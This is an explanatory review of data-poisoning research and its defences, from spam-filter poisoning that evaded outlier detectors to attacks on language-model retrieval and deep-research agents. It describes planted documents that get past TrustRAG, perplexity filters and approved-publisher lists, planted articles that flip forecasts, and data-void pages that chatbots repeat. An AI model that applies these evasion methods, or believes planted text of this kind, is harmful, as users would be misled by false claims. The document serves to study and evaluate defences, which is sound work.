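Some rules do withstand fake accounts. *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures* (Todo, Okada and Yokoo, 2019) discusses one called the target rule. The operator fixes a target in advance, say 3. If the target lies between the lowest and highest reports, the result is the target. Otherwise, the result is the report nearest to the target. Extra accounts can only widen the range of reports, which never brings the result closer to what their owner wants. With the five raters, the result is 3 however many times the last one votes.

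The drawback is that the number of people reporting each value stops mattering. If a thousand people report 8 and one reports 2, the result is still 3. The problem extends beyond the target rule. Todo and colleagues cite a proof that any efficient rule resistant to fake accounts can be replaced, with no participant any worse off, by one that ignores duplicate reports. A rule is efficient if it never chooses a result when another would suit somebody better and nobody worse. For more complicated choices, there may be no efficient rule that resists fake accounts. They prove this for a vote on two criteria with three options each, provided the rule has no element of chance.

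A system that gives weight to the number of raters therefore has to make extra accounts expensive. An attacker needs 1,001 accounts to control the median against 1,000 honest raters. Those accounts cost about $100 at 10 cents each, or about $20,000 if a personhood check raises the price to $20 each. Whether that is enough to deter an attacker depends on what the result is worth to them. Song and colleagues note that industry guidance on feeding outside data to blockchains treats security as a question of what an attack would cost.

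## Do harmful inputs look unusual when their author knows the screen?

A screen can remove a harmful input only if that input differs from honest ones in something the screen measures. Random errors often do, and so do planted inputs whose authors didn't consider the screen. But someone who knows the screen can look for inputs that do damage without looking unusual. The small shifts in *A Little Is Enough* and the HiDRA attack both did damage this way in federated learning. Similar attacks have mostly worked in tests on other training data and on text for language models, although some datasets restrict attackers much more than others.

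### Five detectors and 3% planted data

Researchers designed many early attacks on training data without considering defences, and removing outliers worked well against these attacks. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes attacks designed to get past outlier detectors, and reports that a few planted examples could do a lot of damage.

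One of their tests used a spam filter. The training data were 4,137 emails from the standard Enron collection, each labelled as spam or not and represented by how often it contained each of 5,116 words. The attacker added 3% more, about 124 emails, choosing their word counts and labels. The defender scored all the emails with an outlier detector and removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, about 213 emails in total, which is more than the attacker had added. The defender then trained a linear classifier on the rest. This kind of classifier gives each word a weight and adds up the weights to decide whether an email is spam.

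The team tried five detectors, chosen to cover a broad range of approaches.

| Detector | What it removes | Why the planted emails passed |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Emails far from the average of their class | They stayed just inside the limit |
| Slab | Emails far from their class average along the line joining the two averages | They stayed just inside the limit |
| Loss | Emails that a model trained on all the data fits badly | The model learned to fit them |
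| Subspace | Emails that don't follow the main patterns of variation | They were similar enough to become part of those patterns |
| Nearest neighbours | Emails far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | They had each other as neighbours |

The attacker didn't know which detector the defender would use, so the planted emails had to get past all five. Even against the best detector, the attack raised the spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24%. In a second test, on 25,000 film reviews from IMDB, it raised the error rate of a classifier that judged whether reviews were positive from 12% to 29%. Older attacks were much less effective. One common type, which the team had modified to respect the distance limits, never raised the spam filter's error rate above 10%.

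Planted examples making up 3% of the data can add 21 percentage points of error because practical classifiers minimise a penalty that keeps growing as an example gets further onto the wrong side of the boundary. A few planted examples can then carry a very large penalty, and the classifier will misclassify many honest emails to reduce it. A single huge value can distort the mean for much the same reason. If the classifier instead minimised its number of mistakes, planted data could add only about 3 points to its error on the training set, but that is very hard to compute.

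### Staying together and staying within the limits

The attacks exploited two properties of the detectors. The first is that several detectors assess an input by whether other inputs resemble it. The nearest-neighbour detector therefore classes a planted email far from all the honest ones as normal if five more are planted close to it.

Koh and colleagues prove that grouping the planted emails need not make them less damaging. For linear classifiers of the usual kinds, an attacker who can make training produce a particular model by planting many different examples can get the same model by planting copies of just two, one in each class. The proof assumes that the screen accepts a fixed region with no dents or holes, which is roughly true of the other four detectors. A check for duplicates would catch exact copies but miss slightly varied ones.

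The distance and slab detectors are harder to fool by grouping harmful emails together, because they depend on class averages that 3% of the data can't move far. The attacker instead looked for the most damaging emails that these detectors would still accept. High-dimensional data leave plenty of room for this, because honest inputs are also far from the average. The distance limit was still essential, because without one an attacker could change the model as much as they liked. The slab detector reduced the damage by a few points. Removing the nearest-neighbour and subspace detectors would have made no difference.

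Detectors like these suit independent errors, which rarely produce the same value. If a typing error is equally likely to produce any of 1,000 wrong values, the chance that six independent errors all produce the same one is one in a million billion. Close neighbours are then reasonable evidence that an input is genuine. This reasoning fails when one person can submit the same wrong value six times.

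Cherapanamjeri and Lee (2024), in *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination*, prove a general version of this difference by comparing planted data with "heavy-tailed" data, in which extreme values occur naturally and independently. They show that if an estimator makes no random choices and copes with an adversary who can change up to a tenth of the data, it also copes with heavy-tailed data. Suppose that for 90% of possible samples, the estimator gives a good answer whatever the adversary changes. Nearly every other sample can be turned into one of these by changing at most a tenth of its points, so the estimator must give a good answer there too.

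Cherapanamjeri and Lee show that some of the best possible estimators for heavy-tailed data, where extreme values occur naturally, break down against an adversary. A pre-processing step could rescue them only by removing almost all the planted outliers, or by leaving only outliers with nearly the right mean and a small variance. Most of the protection would then come from the pre-processing. A screen's good record against natural outliers is therefore weak evidence that it will stop planted ones.

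Koh and colleagues also tested regularisation, a standard technique that stops a model from fitting individual examples too closely and so might limit the influence of each input. With the distance detector, more regularisation generally led to more errors. The model became less able to fit the planted and honest emails at the same time, and it made more mistakes on the honest ones. Results with the loss detector were more mixed, since changing the model sometimes exposed emails that had previously passed.

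### How far the 2018 result goes

The attacker in these tests knew a lot, including the clean training data, the test data and the training method. When the defender used a training procedure or penalty that the attacker didn't expect, the attacks still worked against four of the detectors, but the loss detector greatly reduced the damage. Keeping the model secret can therefore help in some cases, but relying on this is risky.

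The attacks also operated on word counts, and the planted emails didn't have to correspond to readable text. A human checking them might have noticed this, or disagreed with their labels. All the models were linear, and Koh and colleagues leave open whether the same attacks would work on neural networks, where training can produce different models depending on its random starting point.

The results varied a lot between datasets. On pictures of dogs and fish, the error rate rose only from 1% to 8%, and on pictures of the handwritten digits 1 and 7 it hardly changed. The same three researchers had proved in an earlier paper that no attack of this size could do much damage on the digits when the distance and slab detectors were in place. The two digits are easy to tell apart, and there are 13,007 images with only 784 features each. The film reviews have 89,527 features, more than three for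 every review, and their two classes overlap more. The researchers suspect that these differences made the text datasets more vulnerable, but they call this speculation.

### Spreading planted documents apart

TrustRAG and similar screens for retrieved text treat passages whose embeddings are close together as a warning sign, so an attacker who knows this wants the planted passages to be far apart. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed to do this. Its planted documents mix the false claim with ordinary text on the subject, which is altered so that the documents' embeddings spread out. They also avoid repeating the user's question, which earlier attacks included so that search systems would fetch their documents.

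The main comparison used 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one document. The attacker added ten documents per question to a pool of 5.2 million, and the system read the top five results. The table gives attack success rates for CamoDocs and the older PoisonedRAG attack against seven defences.

| Defence | GPT-5.4-mini, PoisonedRAG | GPT-5.4-mini, CamoDocs | Claude Haiku 4.5, PoisonedRAG | Claude Haiku 4.5, CamoDocs |
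|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents that repeat the question | 9.2% | 75.5% | 1.9% | 72.2% |
| Majority vote over separate answers | 60.4% | 69.4% | 56.5% | 63.7% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 52.4% | 61.3% | 47.3% | 56.2% |
| Isolation forest | 62.2% | 75.7% | 61.2% | 72.2% |
| Language model as filter | 62.8% | 70.0% | 65.0% | 67.7% |
| Re-ranking by relevance | 61.3% | 56.8% | 62.5% | 45.3% |
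| TrustRAG | 5.6% | 23.9% | 3.7% | 8.3% |
| Average | 44.84% | 61.80% | 42.59% | 55.09% |

The averages of 61.80% and 55.09% are high, but they are weak evidence about density filters, because TrustRAG is the only one of the seven defences that looks for dense groups. Most of the others also did badly against PoisonedRAG. For example, Voting and RobustRAG only work if planted documents are a minority of those retrieved, and here they were not. More than half of the increase in the average for GPT-5.4-mini comes from the check for repeated questions, which CamoDocs is designed to avoid.

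Against TrustRAG, spreading out the documents' embeddings made the attack two to four times as successful, but it still failed most of the time. Jung and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to test what made the attack more successful. Mixing in ordinary text without spreading the embeddings gave a success rate of 11.5%. Adding the spreading step raised this to 28.7%, and a final step that made the text more readable raised it to 29.1%. Changing words at random gave only 16.3%.

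They also tried replacing TrustRAG's clustering method with DBSCAN, which groups points only where enough of them lie within a set distance of each other. The documents were so dispersed that DBSCAN classed at least 94% of them as isolated and removed none. The attack succeeded 37% to 39% of the time. The remaining protection presumably came from TrustRAG's later stage, in which the language model compares the documents with information from its training.

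Planted documents can't spread out without limit, because the search system has to fetch them. For any set of documents,

average squared distance to the question = average squared distance to their own centre + squared distance from that centre to the question.

The spread around the centre therefore can't exceed the average distance to the question. This limit also applies to honest documents, which makes it less useful to the defender. An attacker only needs to match the spread of honest documents, and a search system that fetched only documents very close to the question would reduce the spread of both honest and malicious ones.

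The attack is weaker on other datasets because its documents need to be retrieved. With Llama 3.1 8B, CamoDocs averaged 60.8% against the seven defences on HotpotQA, but only 31.6% on Natural Questions and 24.7% on MS MARCO. PoisonedRAG did better on the last two, averaging 41.9% and 42.9%. Replacing the search system used in the main tests with an OpenAI embedding model also reduced CamoDocs' average on HotpotQA to 41.0%.

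### Planted text that is more fluent than honest text

A perplexity screen relies on planted text looking unnatural. On web forums, planted text may look more natural than honest posts, because honest posts contain slang, typing errors and half-finished sentences, and an attacker can have a language model write smoother text.

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech tested this on deep-research agents, which break a question into many web searches and write a report with citations. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The same forum threads and other user-written pages kept appearing for different questions on a topic. One video comparing products came up for all 11 questions in its group. An attacker could therefore choose a page to edit without knowing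 which questions people would ask.

To simulate an attack without posting anything false online, the researchers intercepted the search results and added about 13 words to one page per topic. The added words promoted an invented product or business, such as a restaurant in Austin. The search returned the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the system, and when it did, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the invented name. Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports mentioned it.

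The attack also worked when the agents read whole Reddit threads instead of short search extracts. The added text was about 130 words at the end of a thread and made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything retrieved. When the agents received it, 30% to 53% of their reports mentioned the invented name.

After the team released a draft, moderators of a medical supplements forum said people were already trying such attacks there. The researchers then tested 460 supplement questions adapted from real posts, and 10% of the reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

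Zhang and colleagues tested perplexity screening on 300 honest extracts and 300 of similar length that contained planted text. They scored it by AUROC (the AUC used earlier to compare outlier detectors), where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Score | Honest average | Planted average | AUROC if low scores are suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under GPT-2 | 3.51 | 3.29 | 0.675 |
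| Rank of each word among the model's guesses | 1.88 | 1.78 | 0.615 |
| Binoculars, a detector of AI-written text | 1.17 | 1.14 | 0.650 |

(The first two rows appear to give logarithms. The perplexities themselves would be about 33 and 27.)

The planted text was more predictable on all three measures. An ordinary perplexity screen, which removes text with high scores, would have an AUROC of about 0.33, so it would do worse than removing extracts at random.

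Reversing the screen to remove unusually fluent text isn't a good solution either. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a threshold that catches half the planted extracts would also remove about 31% of the honest ones. If one extract in every hundred is planted, only about one in 62 of the removed extracts would be a planted one. The reversed screen would also penalise people who write carefully or use software to correct their English.

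The planted text in this attack passed because a language model had written it in a natural style, though nothing in the attack was tuned to get past a perplexity screen. A screen can therefore fail even when the attacker doesn't know about it. CamoDocs, by contrast, alters words to spread out the embeddings, which makes the text harder to read. Its documents had an average perplexity of about 400 under the same model, GPT-2. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different kinds of text, but a perplexity screen may be more likely to catch CamoDocs than a plausible forum comment.

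### Blocking sources, asking a judge and checking the report

Zhang and colleagues considered three other defences. The simplest is to ignore sites where anyone can post. They tested this on Co-STORM by blocking eight domains, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. Blocking these sites stops attacks planted on them, whatever the planted text looks like. It also reduced the average number of pages retrieved per question from 12.5 to 10.2, and the number of citations from 14.9 to 12.9.

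The paper says that blocking makes reports worse, but the measured effect was small. A language model's average rating of the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source diversity fell from 0.604 to 0.585. The researchers note that these measures may miss the loss of first-hand experience, which is often the reason to consult a forum. Blocking could also harm OmniThink's reports more, because it retrieves only about six pages per question and nearly a quarter of them are user-written. A list of eight domains doesn't cover smaller forums or hacked ordinary websites.

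Commercial systems differ a lot in how much they cite user-written pages, which made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports but only 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research's. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's system avoids these pages or reads them without citing them.

The second option is to have a language model judge each extract before the agent uses it. Judging only user-written pages would increase model calls by 7% to 11%, and judging every page would increase them by 33% to 61%. The study did not measure how many planted extracts a judge would catch. The CamoDocs tests give some indication, though for a different attack. Their language-model filter was a 20-billion-parameter model trained for safety classification, and the attack still succeeded about 70% of the time. The filter did better against documents with explicit instructions to the model, where the attack's success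 rate fell to 38% for GPT-5.4-mini and 21% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The last option is to check the finished report. Zhang and colleagues measured the embedding similarity between each successfully poisoned report and the clean report on the same question. The averages for the three systems were between 0.86 and 0.89. Clean reports on different questions within a topic were less alike, with averages between 0.72 and 0.80. A check for reports that look out of place on their topic would therefore miss the poisoned ones.

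This comparison somewhat favours the attacker, because two reports on the same question should resemble each other more than reports on different questions. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have been a stricter test. But the conclusion is probably right, since one false recommendation changes very little of a 500-word report. A useful screen would have to test individual claims, for example by checking whether a recommended restaurant exists.

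### Does it help to hide the data?

Some theorems comparing adaptive and oblivious adversaries seem to give more reason for hope. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, asked whether seeing the honest sample gives an adaptive adversary any real advantage over an oblivious one.

Seeing the data clearly helps an adversary against some methods. Suppose a program flips a fair coin 10,000 times and raises an alarm if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. An adversary who can't see the flips can bias the coin but can't control the last two digits of the total, so the chance of an alarm stays close to 1%. An adversary who sees the flips can set off the alarm every time by changing at most 50 of them, or 0.5% of the data.

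The solution, called subsampling, is to collect far more flips than the program needs, let the adversary corrupt them, and then give the program a random 10,000. The adversary can adjust the large collection but can't predict the last two digits of the total in the program's sample, and corruption that suited one sample has no special effect on another.

Blanc and colleagues proved that subsampling works for any method if the adversary can only add data. They also showed that methods which use the data only through averages don't need subsampling, because seeing the sample gives the adversary little extra power over them. As far as they knew, every method with a proven guarantee against adversarial corruption could be written to use only averages. They conjectured that subsampling would work for other kinds of corruption too, and Blanc and Valiant later proved this.

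The general theorem applies to any method that needs n inputs. Collect m inputs, let an adaptive adversary corrupt them, and run the method on n of them chosen at random. If m is of order

n⁴ (ln d)² / δ⁴,

then for any outcome, the highest probability the adversary can achieve is within δ of what an oblivious adversary could achieve against the original method. Here d is the number of values that a corrupted input could take.

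For a method that needs 100 star ratings, with five possible values and δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 2.6 trillion ratings, ignoring constants. Fewer may be enough in practice, but Blanc and Valiant prove that some tasks do need much more data. One such task is estimating how many numbered tickets are in a barrel by drawing tickets, putting each one back, and counting repeats. With a million tickets, 2,000 draws produce about two repeated pairs. An adaptive adversary, who sees the draws, can delete one ticket from each pair, which leaves no evidence that the number of tickets is limited. An oblivious adversary can't do this because it doesn't know which tickets will repeat. The number of draws needed is roughly the square root of the number of tickets against the oblivious adversary, but roughly the full number of tickets against the adaptive one.

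### Why the theorem doesn't rescue a fixed screen

The theorem's "oblivious" adversary hasn't seen the sample, but it can know everything about the method, including any screen, and choose the most damaging corruption for that method. Most experiments on screens use weaker attackers, who don't take the screen into account. A good result against those attackers doesn't satisfy the theorem's starting assumption, so the theorem doesn't show that collecting more data would make the screen work against sophisticated attackers.

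The theorem also implies that if an oblivious adversary can defeat a screen, an adaptive one can defeat the subsampled version about as often. Subsampling would probably change little in the spam test. If the defender collected a hundred times as many emails, 3% of them planted, and trained on a random hundredth, the training data would still contain about 124 planted emails in the same tight groups. Koh and colleagues' attacks also don't seem to exploit quirks of a particular sample, since regularisation, which makes a model less sensitive to such quirks, tended to help the attacker.

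The theorem is also hard to apply to retrieved text because it assumes that honest inputs are independent draws from one distribution, whereas a search system picks the pages closest to a question. Reading a small random sample of a much larger set of results would reduce the attacker's advantage, but it would also leave out most of the relevant pages.

The theorem is more useful for deciding what to keep secret. Blanc and Valiant conclude that hiding the data provides little protection beyond what subsampling could provide. They recommend that practitioners try subsampling even if they're unsure which kind of adversary they face. It should help in at least one realistic case. Researchers had found that a standard way of choosing the relevant variables in a regression often fails if the adversary sees the data before adding to it, but works if the adversary doesn't. Blanc and colleagues'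 result implies that subsampling would fix this.

### What kind of test would settle the question

An attack that succeeds shows that harmful inputs can pass a screen, but one that fails may only show that the attacker didn't try hard enough. For the same reason, testing with a fixed list of attacks makes defences against hidden instructions look stronger than they are, because a real attacker can keep changing the wording until something works. A convincing test therefore gives the attacker full knowledge of the screen and enough time to design an attack for it. Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested SafeguardSGD this way, but the published tests of RandEigen weren't done this way.

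Evaluations should report the damage from the best attack against each defence. A real system uses a particular defence, and its attacker will choose an attack that works against it, so an average over defences, like the 61.80% for CamoDocs, doesn't describe the risk to any real system. In Jung and colleagues' tests on GPT-5.4-mini, CamoDocs succeeded 56.8% of the time against re-ranking. CorruptRAG, which plants a short document presenting the false answer as an update, succeeded 82.4% of the time, and this is the figure to use when considering re-ranking as a defence.

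Screens also need testing in the combinations that people would use. Nearest-neighbour detectors miss planted inputs that are close together, while density filters miss ones that are far apart. Spreading documents out can make them less fluent, which a perplexity screen might detect. Evading all three screens is harder than evading one, but may still be possible, since Koh and colleagues' planted emails passed five detectors at once. The test should also count how many honest inputs the combination removes at the thresholds that stopped the attack, because a screen could stop every attack by rejecting everything.

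Even a thorough attack gives only a lower limit on the possible damage. A proof can give an upper limit, as RobustRAG's certification does for individual questions, and the answer is clearest where the two limits are close. For the handwritten digits, the proof showed that a small planted share could do little damage, and the later attacks did little. On that dataset, with those two detectors, a harmful input does have to look unusual. For the emails and film reviews, the same method of proof couldn't rule out serious damage, and the attacks then caused it.

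The answer can also depend on how many inputs the attacker plants. When the attacker could enlarge the digit data by 30% instead of 3%, the researchers' earlier attack raised the error rate by 39 percentage points against the same two detectors. It did this partly by moving the class averages that the slab detector relied on.

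## Are harmful inputs few and independent?

The filters, medians and votes in the earlier sections all lose their guarantees once most of the inputs are harmful. Planting a majority of a million star ratings would be expensive, but a language model often answers from only five or ten documents, where three or six harmful pages make a majority.

### Why one half is the limit

Suppose a clinic receives 100 reports of its waiting time. Fifty cluster around 20 minutes and fifty around 40, with the same spread. Either group could be the honest one, and the reports would look the same in both cases. Any method must therefore give the same answer in both, and will be wrong by at least 10 minutes in one. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) uses a similar symmetrical case to explain why accurate estimation seems impossible once half the data are fake. Collecting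 more reports doesn't help. Knowing how much honest reports vary doesn't help either, since an attacker can copy the spread.

In a simple vote, the number of harmful inputs matters less than how many of them support the same wrong answer. Suppose 30 of 100 websites give the right year for a company's founding, and the other 70 make independent mistakes, with two websites giving each of 35 wrong years. The right year wins because it has 30 votes and each wrong year has only two. But if 31 of the 70 agree on one wrong year, that year wins.

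### A list of candidate answers

One way round the limit is list-decodable learning, in which an algorithm returns a short list of answers and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth. For the clinic, the list would be 20 and 40 minutes. If a fifth of the inputs are honest, an attacker can build four fake groups of the same size, so the list needs at least five entries. Charikar and colleagues explain why it needn't be much longer. Planted inputs that resemble the honest ones can bias the answer only a little, and those that differ a lot form a separate group that the algorithm can list as another candidate.

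Their guarantee is fairly loose. If α is the honest share and σ bounds the spread of honest inputs in any direction, the error is of order σ/√α, ignoring logarithms. That is 2.2σ when a fifth of the inputs are honest. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, prove that a longer list can be more accurate. For normal data with variance 1 in every direction, an error of δ takes a list of about

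exp(ln²(1/α)/δ²)

entries, ignoring a constant in the exponent. With a quarter of the inputs honest, the formula gives 7 entries for an error of 1, about 2,200 for an error of 0.5, and 10⁸³ for an error of 0.1. The number of features makes no difference to the length of the list. However, the guarantee for their faster algorithm requires a number of inputs that grows exponentially with that length, so high accuracy is out of reach in practice.

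A question-answering system could similarly report that four pages give one answer and two give another. The user can then choose between them, sometimes using knowledge of the subject that the system lacks.

### A small trusted sample

Choosing from the list takes outside information, but often very little. If the clinic's staff time one patient's wait at 21 minutes, they can rule out the answer of 40. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model, in which a few inputs are known to be honest and the rest could be anything. Picking the right entry from a list of m should take on the order of log m trusted inputs.

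The two approaches are closely related. Suppose three trusted inputs would be enough to produce a good answer, but the analyst has none. They can draw random triples from the untrusted data and compute an answer from each. If a quarter of the data are honest, about one triple in 64 is entirely honest, so a list of the answers from 300 triples will almost certainly include a good one.

A trusted sample is most valuable when inputs have many features. With 1,000 features of variance 1, averaging trusted inputs alone would take about 4,000 of them to reach an error of 0.5. Chen and colleagues' guarantee requires about 31, ignoring constants, if the analyst also has a very large untrusted dataset in which a quarter of the inputs are honest. With a single feature, four trusted inputs would reach the same error without the untrusted data.

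Adding more trusted inputs doesn't always improve the result. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) notes that in typical results for this model, the error depends on the share of honest inputs but doesn't shrink as the clean sample grows. The trusted inputs also have to be representative. If the staff time only patients who arrive at the quietest hour, they may very confidently pick the wrong answer.

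### News articles written to change a forecast

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested how many planted articles it takes to mislead a language model that forecasts events from the news. They used a collection of 17.4 million news articles and 500 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. For each question, the model could read only articles that a web crawler had collected in the 60 days before the forecast date, so it couldn't look up the result.

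1. Write five search queries, and fetch the 20 articles whose embeddings are closest to the queries and the question.
2. Rate each article's relevance from 1 to 6, and keep the best.
3. Summarise those articles, make five forecasts from the summaries, and take the median.

The three forecasters used small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two ran on Qwen2.5, and one of these was instructed to be cautious and had a stricter relevance filter. The third ran on Hermes 3. The imagined attacker can publish articles but can't see the queries or alter the model. To simulate the attack, Lu and Zhang had a language model write articles supporting a chosen answer and added them to their own copy of the collection.

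When the ordinary Qwen forecaster's initial forecast was below 50%, one planted article per question pushed it above 50% in 56% of cases. Three articles flipped 70% of these forecasts, five flipped 74% and ten flipped 89%. Some of these flips would have happened anyway. Running the forecaster again without an attack flipped 12%, because its forecasts are partly random, and adding five balanced articles on the subject flipped 30%.

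| Forecaster | Flipped to "yes" by five balanced articles | Flipped to "yes" by five planted articles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ordinary | 30% | 74% |
| Qwen, cautious | 23% | 77% |
| Hermes | 32% | 76% |

There is no matching figure for a single balanced article. If such an article would flip 12% to 30% of forecasts, the single planted article's slant accounts for 26 to 44 of the 56 percentage points.

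Five planted articles raised the model's forecast probability that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 from 15% to 95%. One author had written all five, but the model treated them as separate reports that agreed, and its reasoning cited them as recent confirmed developments.

The forecasting models were inaccurate even before the attack. Their Brier scores (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) ranged from 0.184 to 0.250. Forecasting 15% for every question, the share that resolved "yes", would have scored 0.127. The models tended to treat any coverage of a possible event as a sign that it would happen, and the attack exploits this tendency. Lu and Zhang acknowledge that larger models may be less easily swayed by such coverage.

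### Why stricter relevance filtering backfired

The planted articles averaged a relevance rating of 5.8, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones, because their author wrote them for the question. Raising the relevance threshold therefore removes mostly genuine articles. Suppose 5 of 20 articles are planted. A filter that passes 90% of the planted articles and 30% of the genuine ones leaves 4.5 of each on average, so the planted share rises from 25% to 50%. A stricter filter that passes 80% and 10% leaves 4 planted and 1.5 genuine articles, which raises the share to 73%.

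The cautious forecaster kept at most five articles, of which 3.7 on average were planted. The ordinary one kept at most ten, of which 4.1 on average were planted. The attack moved the cautious forecaster's probabilities by 22 points and the ordinary one's by 18, after subtracting the effect of balanced articles. The two also had different instructions, so the filter may not explain the whole difference, but the more cautious instructions clearly didn't make up for the filter.

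### How three defences gave way

Lu and Zhang tried three defences on the ordinary Qwen forecaster, one at a time. Each worked against one form of the attack and failed against another.

| Defence | Attack it stopped | Forecasts flipped | Attack that got through | Forecasts flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of approved publishers | Five articles from obscure publishers | 14% | The same articles under approved names | 77% |
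| Separate forecasts and a median | One article | 18% | Five articles | 52% |
| Perplexity filter | Five articles in the generator's usual style | None left to have an effect | Five articles with more varied wording | 67% |

The approved list contained the 2,000 publishers that appeared most often in the collection. It failed because the publisher's name was only a label that the attacker could fill in. A system that checks the web address it fetched a page from would be harder to fool, but an attacker could still place an article on an approved site by hacking it or paying for sponsored content. The model itself gave no protection, because articles had almost the same effect whether they were labelled as coming from major news agencies or obscure sites.

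The second defence borrows RobustRAG's method of having the model answer from each document separately. The forecaster made about seven forecasts, including one with no document, and took the median. One planted article can't control the median of seven forecasts, but five can. The defence is still worth having because it improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222 when there was no attack.

The perplexity filter removed text that was too predictable. Under the forecaster's own model, the median perplexity was 2.9 for planted articles and 8.9 for genuine ones, so a threshold that removed 5% of the genuine articles removed every planted one. More varied wording raised the planted articles' median to 5.8, and the filter then caught only 31% of them.

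### How a majority becomes cheap

Lu and Zhang's questions mostly concerned events that news outlets had covered. On an obscure subject, an attacker may have no competition. Researchers use the term "data void" for a search for which little or no reliable material exists. Some voids are temporary, such as those in the first hours after a disaster. An attacker can also create one by inventing a name for something, such as a food supplement, and getting people to search for it.

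For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published one web page on each of 56 subjects with little existing coverage, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers. The rate was 42% for pages on established sites or on new sites submitted to search engines by hand, so pages on new sites left for search engines to find must have appeared much less often. The models attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted content they used or cited. Asking in a sceptical tone made little difference.

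The questions in these tests used the attacker's own terms. A parent who asks whether an invented supplement is safe will find the planted page, but one who asks which supplements are safe for children probably won't. So the attacker also needs a way to spread the supplement's name.

Thomas Germain's page about hot dogs filled a data void by itself, and later coverage may have reinforced its claim. Katie Notopoulos, a journalist at Business Insider, published a rival page that put her first, but the chatbot went on naming Germain. Germain told Scientific American that he guessed this was because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated the original claim, even though the BBC article said it was false. If he is right, the chatbot treated a correction as support for the claim. He had also written a page about traffic police who hula-hoop, and when the interviewer searched for the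 subject, Google's AI Overview described two of his invented officers.

According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), Google clarified in May 2026 that its spam policy covers attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search results. It added no new rules. The policy gives Google grounds to remove pages used for this once it finds them.

Searching again doesn't necessarily provide independent evidence, because similar searches return many of the same pages, as the deep-research tests showed with forum threads. Some systems even repeat the same query. *Ask Again* (2026), a study of repeated questions to AI search engines, found that Perplexity used the same query throughout 298 of 400 sets of trials.

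### Copies that pass for corroboration

A false report can gain a majority without further effort from its author if other sites copy it. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English news articles and found that 18.9% were near-copies of an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out most of the original collection, including many of the matching articles. Of 150 matched pairs examined, 52 carried the same news agency story, 40 came from papers with the same owner and 22 were licensed from elsewhere. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate.

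They then gave four language models false claims about invented people and asked whether the claims were true. The table shows how often each model accepted them.

| Model | One report | Three identical reprints | Three reprints, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

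A model that counted sources correctly would have the same figure in all three columns. Llama and phi4 treated reprints as confirmation, with or without the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but overcorrected, giving less weight to three labelled reprints than to a single report. With the note, it also rejected true claims about invented people.

### Counting sources instead of documents

Journalists often require two independent sources for a story, and ten newspapers printing the same agency report count as one source. Some tests of AI search now make this distinction. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), for example, checks whether an answer relies on at least two sources, and then separately checks whether they are independent.

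One way to detect copying is to look for shared mistakes. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) gives an example in which five sources list the employers of five researchers. The first source is right about all five, and the third is wrong about three. The fourth and fifth sources copy the third, so a majority vote gets those three researchers wrong.

Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared right answers, because a question usually has many possible wrong answers and only one right one. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, and each question has 100 equally likely wrong answers. If the sources are independent, they give the same wrong answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2/100, or 0.0004. If one copies 80% of its answers from the other, the probability is about 0.16, 400 times as high. The probability that they give the same right answer is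 0.64 if they are independent and 0.77 if one copies, which hardly distinguishes the two cases.

The wrong answers aren't known at the start, so the algorithm alternates between estimating who copies whom, which answers are true and how accurate each source is. It gives likely copies less weight in the vote. If a source has a 90% chance of being a copier, and copiers take 80% of their answers from elsewhere, its vote counts as 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28 of a full vote.

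Dong and colleagues tested this on author lists from 877 online bookshops, checking the results against the covers of 100 books. Simple voting got 71% of the lists right. Allowing for copying raised this to 83%, and also allowing for accuracy and similar spellings raised it to 89%. Being copied a lot was no sign of quality, as a vote among the ten or so most-copied shops got only 58% right.

This method needs a long record of answers from each source, which a chatbot that has fetched five pages about one supplement may not have. An attacker who knows the method could also run sites that are accurate about everything except the planted claim, so that they share hardly any mistakes.

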